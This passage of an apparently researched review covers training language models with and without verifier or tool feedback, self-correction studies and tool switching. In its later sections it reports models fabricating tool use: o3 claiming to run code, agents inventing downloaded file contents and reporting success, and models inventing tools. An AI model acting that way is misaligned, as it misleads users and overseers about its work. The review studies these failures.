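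However, the two policies may not have trained on the same number of programs. An always-on attempt contains two programs and an ordinary attempt contains one, so the always-on policy could have trained on twice as many in the same number of steps. A baseline that wrote two independent programs per attempt would show whether the feedback itself made the difference. The study also covers only one model and one task.

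After training, revision barely raised the share of programs that ran, and similarity to the target rose only from 0.538 to 0.545. On a smaller set of 150 figures, revision improved 76% of first drafts that scored below 0.4 but only 23% of those in the best group, where it lowered scores on average. Keeping the better of the two drawings raised the share that ran to 94.18%.

### Agents that read messages from a simulator

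Two older studies used much smaller models and gave them messages about individual actions. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as putting one object next to another. The simulator sent a message when the agent broke a rule, for example by walking into a wall, or completed part of the task. The agent was a small transformer trained on recordings of a policy acting at random.

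The agent's other input was either the instruction or a number for the target reward. McCallum and colleagues added rule messages, progress messages or both to each, making six combinations. They compared each combination with an agent trained on the same input without messages. At test time, they either supplied real messages or replaced them with a meaningless constant.

When tested without messages on tasks like those in training, five of the six agents met 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points more of their goals than the always-off baseline. Supplying the messages unexpectedly made those five agents worse, by 0.2 to 10.0 points. McCallum and colleagues suspect this happened because the messages a trained agent receives differ too much from those in the recordings of random behaviour.

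The sixth agent, which had the instruction and progress messages, showed the usual pattern of dependence. It scored 1.3 points below its baseline when it received no messages and 2.9 points above when it did. These are averages over eight kinds of task with large differences between them, so the direction is more informative than the exact numbers.

*E²CL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to generate their own feedback for when the simulator provided none. The agents planned household chores in VirtualHome, a simulator that reports an error if, for example, an agent tries to open a door from across the room. They learned to predict these messages and to correct an action after reading one. At test time, the agent received no messages from the simulator. It proposed an action, wrote the message it expected, and proposed another action if that message was an error.

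An agent trained only to imitate expert plans produced plans for new chores that the simulator could execute 35% of the time. Training on messages and corrections raised this to 47% even when the agent did not check its actions at test time, and to 57% when it did. Checking did not bring the plans closer to the experts' plans, so it mainly removed impossible actions. Part of the gain from training may come from the extra data, which included corrections written by GPT-4o.

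Errors in which an agent tried to hold too many things at once fell the most, by 94.4%. An agent can work out from its past actions whether its hands are full, so this is a clear case of computation-bound help.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agent with other kinds of feedback. It did worst with random messages, better with a correct true-or-false verdict, better still with messages it generated itself, and slightly better again with the simulator's real messages. Explanations seem to be more useful than a bare verdict, although the agent had trained on error messages and may not have learned to use a plain "false".

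### Feedback that only the teacher reads

A policy can also learn from test results without receiving them as input. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) did this with on-policy self-distillation, which *Tool-to-Self* also used. The student writes a program from the problem alone, while the teacher's prompt also contains the failed tests and error messages.

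In earlier versions, the teacher could only use feedback as well as the original model did. As the student improved, the teacher got worse at telling good programs from bad ones. Li and colleagues therefore train the teacher too. For each program, they calculate

score = β · log [ π(program | problem and feedback) / π(program | problem) ]

where π is the probability the model gives to the program and β is a constant. Training raises this score for correct programs and lowers it for incorrect ones. Apart from β, the formula is the same as the one Xia and colleagues used for hint reliance, but with the opposite aim. Their hinter tried to keep the value low, since the policy itself read the hint. Here a high value for correct programs is good, because it means that the teacher has learned something from the feedback that it can pass on.

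The table shows the percentage of problems in part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, that Qwen3-8B solved without feedback. GRPO, which uses the tests only for the reward, is the always-off baseline.

| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 28.05 |
| GRPO | 45.61 |
| Self-distillation, teacher not trained | 47.33 |
| Self-distillation, teacher trained | 49.62 |

The student finished 4 points ahead of the baseline without ever seeing a test result, so p is effectively 1 for it throughout. But the student also gets no practice at repairing a program after a failed test. Teacher and student share the same weights, so the model may have improved at this anyway, but these scores do not measure that.

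Both kinds of self-distillation ended up performing worse than GRPO on mathematics, and also with models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Training the teacher only delayed the decline. Li and colleagues suggest that imprecise feedback restricts the student's exploration in mathematics, and that models without instruction training can't interpret the feedback.

### Feedback only after failure

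*MulFeRL* comes closest to withholding feedback in some episodes. The policy first makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem without feedback. GPT-4o gives feedback only if all eight fail. It describes what went wrong, and the policy then gets up to two more rounds of eight attempts. The policy's output has a fixed slot for feedback that stays empty in the first round, so the absence of feedback is visible.

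In the main test, all policies worked without feedback, and their scores were averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with feedback scored 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for one trained with GRPO alone. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 68.4% and 61.2%. Some of the gain came from the knowledge of GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the feedback. When a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B wrote it instead, the score was 65.6%, which is about three fifths of the gain over GRPO alone. All policies trained for the same number of steps, but the extra rounds took more computing time.

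The policy also scored higher than the others when all of them received feedback on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. Training with occasional feedback therefore improved performance both with and without feedback at test time. Critique-GRPO, which gives feedback more broadly, scored 3.4 and 4.7 points lower than *MulFeRL* when both were tested without feedback. Withholding feedback may explain the gap, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

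### The missing experiment

None of these studies withholds a verifier's verdict or test results in a random fraction of training episodes. Gehring and colleagues trained models with feedback in either every episode or none, and *MulFeRL* provides feedback in response to failure rather than at random.

The scores in *RLEF* allow a rough estimate of the effect of random withholding. If a trainer withheld feedback with probability p and the policy could not predict when, the smaller always-on policy would solve 16.0(1 − p) + 9.5p per cent of the test problems on average, and the always-off policy would solve 10.9(1 − p) + 9.9p per cent. The always-on policy scores higher until p reaches about 0.93, compared with 0.35 for the calculator. For the larger model, the always-on policy scores higher at every p. Random withholding would therefore put little pressure on these policies to change, although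 it would give them more practice without feedback.

A proper test would train policies at several values of p, including 0 and 1, and let each write the same number of programs. Withheld episodes would have to hide the verdict as well as the error message. If the policy gets another try only after failing, it can infer from the request that it failed, so it should either always write three programs or decide for itself when to submit. Its later tries would then be *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without any outside signal about whether it was wrong. The reward would still come from hidden tests. In half of the runs, the prompt would state whether test results will follow.

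Each policy would then attempt new problems with and without test results. The first and last programs it writes for each problem need separate scores, since withholding results during training could improve drafting, revision or both. In the runs without test results, the public tests must not be used to choose the answer.

A coding agent that can run the tests at any time is more likely to become dependent on them. It could run them after every few lines, much as the Countdown policy called its calculator, and might never learn to check its own work. Repeating the experiment with such an agent would be a harder test of always-on training, and there would be more dependence for withholding to prevent.

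The computing time required may be one reason the experiment is missing. A single run of the smaller model in *RLEF* took about 20 hours on 288 graphics processors, so testing five values of p would take 28,800 processor-hours. The drawing task would be an easier place to start, because Tian and colleagues trained on only 1,000 figures and already score the first and second programs separately. A trainer would only need to hide the drawing or error status from the model before it writes a random share of the second programs.

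## Models trained to correct themselves with no outside signal

When a test fails, a policy only has to find and fix its mistake. In intrinsic self-correction, no outside signal shows whether the answer is wrong, so the policy has to determine that first. Revising achieves nothing if the policy misses a mistake, and it may make a right answer wrong if the policy flags a mistake that isn't there.

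Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a) · f − a · s

When a model gets 90% of its first answers right, it has nine right answers for every wrong one. Revision then raises accuracy only if f, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is more than nine times s, the fraction of right answers it makes wrong.

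### How an answer key inflates the score

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and revision then fixes 6 of the 30 wrong answers but makes 9 of the 70 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls to 67%. If the experimenter instead uses the answer key to request revisions only for wrong answers, those 9 answers stay right and accuracy rises to 76%, although the model is no better at correcting itself.

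Researchers call such a source of correct verdicts an *oracle*. If the model stops only when the oracle confirms its answer is correct, even guessing can look like self-correction. If each question has four options and the model replaces a rejected answer with another option at random, it fixes 10 of the 30 wrong answers in the first round. If it doesn't retry rejected options, it fixes half of the remaining 20 in the second round, and accuracy reaches 90%.

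*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that several reported successes had depended on an oracle. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

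| Model and test | First answer | Revised, oracle stops | Revised twice, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell without it. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the first two figures imply that revision fixed about 35% of the wrong answers, and the third implies that it also made about 13% of the right ones wrong, which was enough to cancel the gain. These estimates are rough because a second round can undo the first. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, random guessing with an oracle would have raised the score from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, so most of GPT-3.5's apparent gain there could have come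 from guessing.

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from how the model is asked to review its answer. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to report any serious problems with its answer, one round of revision lowered its GSM8K score from 62.0% to 43.5%. When they asked it only to verify the answer and explain, the score fell only to 58.0%. None of the three wordings they tried on Llama 2 raised its accuracy.

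To be worth using, revision also has to improve accuracy more than other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the method answered 83.0% of GSM8K questions correctly, while a majority vote among nine independent answers was correct on 88.2%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider literature and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They criticised experiments that relied on oracles and experiments that used needlessly weak prompts for the first answer. Huang and colleagues had measured the effect of weak prompts on a task where the model writes a sentence containing given words. With the prompts from an earlier study, revision raised the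 score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the initial prompt gave clearer instructions, first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues argue that feedback is the bottleneck in self-correction, because models can usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism. They found exceptions in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. One is the Game of 24, a puzzle much like Countdown, in which a model can check a solution by evaluating the expression to see if it equals 24. This check still requires correct arithmetic, and the annealed Countdown policy made arithmetic errors.

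### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to correct their own answers without outside feedback. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. An answer checker sets the reward during training, but its verdict never enters the model's input. The model therefore trains under the conditions in which people will use it, with feedback always withheld (p = 1).

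Kumar and colleagues tried imitation before turning to reinforcement learning. One method, STaR, trained the model on its own successful revisions. Another, Pair-SFT, trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. The table shows results on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark, as percentages of all 500.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
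|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | not reported | not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The basic STaR data contained only examples whose first answer needed changing, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of these errors, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. With Pair-SFT, the same addition produced a policy that never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*, in which the policy learns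 to give the best first answer it can and then change little or nothing.

The other failure is *distribution shift*. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed which mistakes it made, so the fixed set no longer represented them well.

Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because the policy always trains on its latest answers, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved during training but the gap between them did not widen. On the training problems, a good first answer followed by a copy receives the same reward as a poor one followed by a successful correction, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

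### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe uses two training stages to discourage the model from copying its first answer. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while a strong penalty keeps first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.

The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the total is

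r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. At α = 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1.

Whenever α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right ones. If training credits the first answer with the whole total, it could encourage bad first answers, a problem Tian and colleagues avoided in their drawing task. This doesn't seem to have happened here, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%, while skipping the first stage lowered it to 61.4%.

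### Gains on mathematics and programming

On MATH, revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe policy's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from making fewer right answers wrong. The share of right answers that revision made wrong (s) fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed (f) rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

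The untrained model is also a weak baseline. A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers was right 61.8% of the time on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, but took twice as many attempts. Still, revision seems to be a reasonable use of the extra attempts. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points, while using half of those answers for revisions before the vote gained 10.5.

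For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained a model on one set of problems (MBPP) and tested it on another (HumanEval). Its first programs were right 52.4% of the time, slightly below the 53.7% before this training, but its second programs were right 64.6% of the time, up from 56.7%. Revision fixed 15.2% of all programs and broke 3.0%. Unlike the policies in *RLEF*, this model was never given test results.

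The same experiment tested self-correction separately from correcting another model's mistakes. The Pair-SFT policy repaired 59.8% of the other model's wrong programs, and the SCoRe policy repaired 60.6%. But the Pair-SFT policy's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs, a drop that a test on other models' mistakes would not have shown.

### Reflection in reasoning models

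SCoRe used models that gave fairly short answers. Newer *reasoning models* write at length before answering, often with remarks such as "wait, let me check". Many learned to do this through reinforcement learning with a verifier that scored the final answer, and others by imitating models trained that way. On average, rechecking now makes their answers more accurate, but it still fails to correct most wrong answers.

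*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reflection changes a model's answer, using eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each possible final answer in the reasoning, and everything after the first counted as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

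The 2% understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so reflection had been correcting, on balance, about a fifth of the problems the model would otherwise have got wrong. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell further, by 5.8 points.

Reinforcement learning did little to improve this reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This looks like the collapse Kumar and colleagues described, in which training improves the first answer but barely changes correction.

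Training models to imitate successful corrections worked no better. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions to the same problems, varying the share of solutions that included a successful correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend as that share increased.

But their method counts only corrections made after a complete answer. A model that catches an algebra mistake while still working gives a better first answer, so some of the improvement in first answers may come from self-correction. To study correction within an answer, researchers insert an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested recovered from some of these errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1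 lost meaningful accuracy.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often they openly correct inserted errors. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered from 42.7% of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions and 81.9% of those in MATH solutions. Models in the R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the GSM8K errors, yet in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their reasoning. Counting only visible corrections can therefore miss many of the errors a model recovers from.

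### Correcting a user's mistake but not one's own

A model can have the knowledge to correct a mistake and still not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, if a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model gave the right answer. If the claim stood in its own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui measures the difference as

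blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot on average, and some corrected errors in their own text better than errors from a user. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97.1% on the GSM8K problems, compared with 13.4% for a model of the same family trained on 600,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on those examples still had a blind spot of 49% on trivially easy questions, answering 90.6% correctly after a user's error and 46.2% after its own.

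Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most ordinary instruction examples contain none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while reasoning examples contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

That seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that imitating corrections achieved little. The difference may come from the tests. Tsui's main scores come from inserted errors rather than the model's own, and Pair-SFT also did well on other models' errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented the same errors as coming from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with the rest.

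Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This is less impressive as self-correction than it sounds, because every example in the benchmark contains an error. The experimenter therefore adds "Wait" only where a correction is needed, much as an oracle would. The score measures how often the word helps fix errors, but not how often it would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

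*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models on three kinds of problems, including arithmetic and logic puzzles, and found that the models corrected a wrong claim more often when it was relabelled as the output of a tool.

### What newer tests add

Stronger models can fix a smaller share of their mistakes than weaker ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that the stronger model's errors are "deeper" because it no longer makes the easy ones. In the formula for revision, f can then fall as a rises, which leaves even less to gain from revising.

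Some measured gains come only from fixing the answer's format. A model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form the grading program can't read, then write it properly the second time. When *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these fixes from changes in the answer itself, mostly in models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, most of the large apparent gains disappeared. The smaller models changed their answers but could not reliably identify which ones needed changing, and the larger models made too few useful changes. A provisional check on much larger models gave a similar result.

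*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, reports that intrinsic self-correction had mixed and often negative effects on arithmetic, everyday reasoning, planning and programming. Performance was above the baseline in every listed comparison that used a reliable verifier, an oracle or a stronger source of feedback. However, some of those comparisons use an oracle to determine when to stop revising, which is the flaw Huang and colleagues described.

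### Would some verdicts in training help?

SCoRe and the usual training of reasoning models always withhold feedback (p = 1), so the policy can't come to rely on a verdict. Because this already prevents reliance, sometimes showing feedback would be justified only if it led to a higher score without feedback than always withholding it does.

No published experiment appears to test this by showing the policy a verdict on its first answer in randomly chosen episodes. When models received feedback in every episode, their unaided first attempts did not reliably improve in *RLEF* but may have improved in the drawing task.

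*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related case. In training, the policy answers a problem, reads a written critique and answers again, but it gets no critiques at test time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers improved the second answer but hardly changed the first, so feedback in training was not enough by itself to improve unaided work.

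What did help was training the policy to produce the revised answer straight from the original problem, as if it had never read the critique. The advantage of a revised answer is

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

The choice of average affects how much signal training provides. Suppose critiques make 95% of revised answers right. If training compared eight revised answers with one another, all eight would be right in about 66% of groups, and those groups would provide no signal. The formula above instead compares revised answers with first answers, so if 30% of first answers are right, each right revision gets an advantage of 0.70. That advantage shrinks toward zero only as the policy learns to answer correctly without the critique.

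Song and colleagues also tried training the policy to predict the critiques. Both methods beat always-off GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing when every policy had a single unaided attempt. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge in the judge's critiques. These results support using feedback during training, but they are little evidence for or against random withholding, because the improvement came from what the policy learned to do with the feedback, not from how often it was available.

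For a policy like SCoRe's, occasional verdicts might help in a more specific way. To fix a wrong answer, the policy has to detect the mistake and then repair it, so

f = (chance of detecting the mistake) × (chance of repairing it once detected)

In an episode with a verdict, the policy practices only repairing errors, because the verdict already shows whether the answer is wrong. Such episodes would also discourage the policy from collapsing into repeating its first answer, since repeating a rejected answer gets no reward on the second attempt. Kumar and colleagues needed a separate training stage and a bonus to get a similar effect. Episodes without a verdict would still be needed to teach the policy when to leave a correct answer unchanged.

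How much a policy could gain from seeing verdicts in only some training episodes depends on whether detecting errors or repairing them is its weaker step. The SCoRe policy left about 34 of every 100 MATH problems wrong after both attempts. An experimenter could show it the verdicts on its first answers to those problems and count how many more it then repairs. If it repairs many more, detection is the weak step, and verdicts in training would give no practice at it. If it repairs hardly any more, it needs more practice at repair, which the mixed training could provide.

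## Models that are told, or must work out, whether feedback is present

A policy that gets verdicts in only some training episodes will usually learn to tell which kind of episode it is in. It can then treat the two kinds as separate tasks and become a *switching policy*, which uses feedback when it judges that feedback is available and works without it otherwise.

If the prompt lists a calculator whenever one is available, training rewards the policy for mental arithmetic only under prompts that don't list one. When a prompt does list one, the calculator always works, so the policy never has to do the arithmetic itself. Some of the skill may carry over to those prompts, since the same weights handle both kinds, but training doesn't require it.

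The sign that feedback is missing does not have to be a statement in the prompt, and it does not have to be reliable. Take the earlier example of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time by relying on a tool that works, never by relying on one that is off, and 60% of the time unaided. It does best to rely on the tool whenever

0.95 · P(tool is on, given the sign) > 0.60

so whenever that probability is above about 0.63. Suppose the tool is off in a fifth of episodes and the sign is right 90% of the time. When the sign indicates "off", there is still a 31% chance that the tool is on, which is low enough for the policy to work alone. If the sign is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 73%, and the best policy always relies on the tool, as it would if the absence were hidden.

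With the 90% sign, the policy scores 0.54 when the tool is off. It falls short of 0.60 only because it scores zero in outages that look like normal operation.

A developer wants a model to change its behavior based on a sign of whether feedback is available if that sign is accurate, as with the on/off input in Sensor Dropout. This switching becomes a weakness when the tool fails and the sign doesn't change, as in the "described but blocked" test of the zoom tool.

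### Tools switched on and off in the prompt

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained two openly released models to switch in this way. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models learned to browse the web, run Python and call functions that a developer defines. They also learned to work with or without these tools, depending on what the system prompt specifies. (The system prompt is the text that sets up a conversation before the user writes anything.)

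The models have three levels of reasoning effort, also set in the system prompt. At higher levels, they write more before answering. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the lowest and highest levels. HLE is a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Model and test | Low effort, tools off | Low effort, tools on | High effort, tools off | High effort, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120b, AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
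| 120b, GPQA-Diamond | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| 120b, HLE | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| 20b, AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 57.5 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| 20b, GPQA-Diamond | 56.8 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| 20b, HLE | 4.2 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

Neither model's performance collapses without tools. On competition mathematics, the tools add 20 to 23 points at low effort but only 5 to 7 at high effort, so longer reasoning can replace most of the interpreter's contribution, as expected when a tool mainly helps with computation. On HLE, the tools help at least as much at high effort as at low effort, and for the smaller model their contribution rises from 2.1 to 6.4 points. Many HLE questions may depend on facts that the models can look up but can't work out.

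The smaller model also depends more on its tools in programming contests. At high effort, its Codeforces rating falls from 2516 to 2230 without a terminal, while the larger model's falls from 2622 to 2463.

The mixed training may not be what produced these results, since there is no version of either model trained with tools always on or always off to compare against. The larger of the two ReTool models kept its unaided accuracy on AIME without mixed training, so gpt-oss might have done so too. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often tools were missing in training, so p is unknown.

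In all these tests, the prompt was accurate about whether the tools were available. Because the weights are public, anyone could test the effect of an inaccurate prompt by listing Python in the system prompt and returning nothing when the model calls it.

### Inventing the missing tool

A model that has learned to use tools may also act as though it has tools when it doesn't. In April 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it a code tool. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, reported that o3 still claimed to have run code. In 71 transcripts, it mentioned a nonexistent machine outside ChatGPT.

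Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes but could not test them from outside OpenAI. One is that o3 may have trained mostly with its tools on, which made conversations without them unfamiliar. If so, training with the tools off more often should help. Another is that training on final answers may reward guessing, and that acting as if it were running code may sometimes lead the model to the right answer. In that case, more practice without tools would not remove the habit and could strengthen it.

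*Tool-to-Self* deliberately teaches something very similar by having its model predict the output of a blocked tool. This is internalisation if the prediction is good and nobody mistakes it for a real result, but it is fabrication if the model tells a user that it ran the tool. A reward for correct answers is the same in both cases.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how training changes a model's tendency to invent tools. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a question that the model could answer only with that tool, such as what time it was in a particular village. They then removed the tool, leaving the model with no tools in one test and an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it couldn't answer. Another model judged whether the response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant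 one.

Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B were trained to use tools with the same data and reward. One called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. Two remedies were then tried on the version that reasoned. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of responses with invented or misused tools, and the last column shows the average reward on ordinary tasks with the right tools available.

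| Training | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Direct tool use | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, then tool use | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to 90.2% to the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise the same. But the version that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its reward shows, so the jump could also come from a stronger habit of using tools. A fairer comparison would stop training that version when its reward reached 0.28.

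Other evidence also suggests that reasoning matters. The same model invented tools more often after training on GSM8K, which involved no tools. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 invented tools far more often than the ordinary versions, 74.3% against 34.8% for the Qwen model. But Qwen3-8B rarely invented a tool when none were available, doing so in 4.1% of its answers with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four questions. When it had an irrelevant tool, the rates were 36.2% and 56.8%.

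The warning not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide made almost no difference. For preference training, Yin and colleagues paired honest admissions with fabrications for cases where the tool was missing, and correct calls with needless refusals for cases where it was present. The model could see whether the tool was missing, and it learned to adjust its behavior to some extent. But it still invented tools more often than before it learned to use them, and it lost about half of what it had gained on ordinary tasks. This training came after the model had learned to use tools, so the results don't show whether mixing in episodes with missing tools from the start would have reduced these problems.

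Such episodes need a different reward. The missing tool is information-bound help, so a policy without it can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission v. If a guess is right with probability g, training favours admission only when

v > g

The usual reward gives nothing for admitting ignorance (v = 0), so a guess that is right one time in twenty scores higher on average. If guesses are never right, every attempt scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the episode. Rewarding only correct answers works when a calculator is withheld, because the policy can still work out the answer, but it doesn't work when a clock is withheld, because the policy has no other way to find the time.

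Newer systems have similar faults. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks that involved reading, writing or searching, with obstacles such as broken or missing tools. The 11 models typically guessed or simulated a result without reporting the problem. In one example, an agent that can't download a file makes up the contents, saves them and reports success. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking shows that OpenAI still tests for deceptive behaviours, including one it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

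### A robot policy that has to read its feedback

A trainer may want a policy to change its behavior based on what the feedback contains, as well as whether it is present. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to follow advice from a large language model that monitors them. A constant error, or *drift*, is added to every movement command and might, for example, pull the robot's hand to the left. The language model estimates the drift by comparing commanded and actual movements. The robot's policy then receives a short text such as "push right, slightly".

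The original policy had never been trained on such advice and reacted to the presence of text more than to its meaning. When there was no drift, adding a 38-word note with no content to its instruction lowered its success rate from 96% to 51%. Opposite pieces of advice moved the arm in the same direction.

To teach the policy to read the advice, Zhang and colleagues ran it on training tasks under various drifts and corrected each planned movement by the amount the language model estimated. The policy learned to produce the corrected movement from the camera images, the instruction and the advice. But each situation came with only one piece of advice, so the policy could learn the correction from the situation and ignore the advice.

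They therefore changed the advice in most of the training samples. In 50%, they replaced it with advice about a different drift and changed the target movement to match. In another 10%, the text was "Feedback: none." and the target was the original plan. If a is the plan and d the drift that the text describes, the target is

a − d

with d = 0 when there is no feedback. Suppose the same situation appears with d = 0.1, d = −0.1 and no feedback. A policy that ignores the text can do no better than the average, a, which is wrong by 0.1 in two of the three cases. A policy that reads it can be right every time.

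In a smaller version of the experiment, adding these altered samples raised success from 47% to 82% under a constant drift and from 56% to 80% under a random one. Zhang and colleagues withhold and falsify the advice to make the policy depend on its content, which is the opposite of trying to prevent reliance.

Without feedback, the policy falls back on its original behaviour, as it should. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on LIBERO tasks left out of the feedback training. The third row has a slight advantage because it allows two attempts at each task and more time per attempt.

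| Policy | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no feedback | 9 | 42 | 96 |
| Original, feedback added to instruction | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Trained, no feedback (two attempts) | 7 | 40 | 97 |
| Trained, with feedback | 87 | 84 | 89 |

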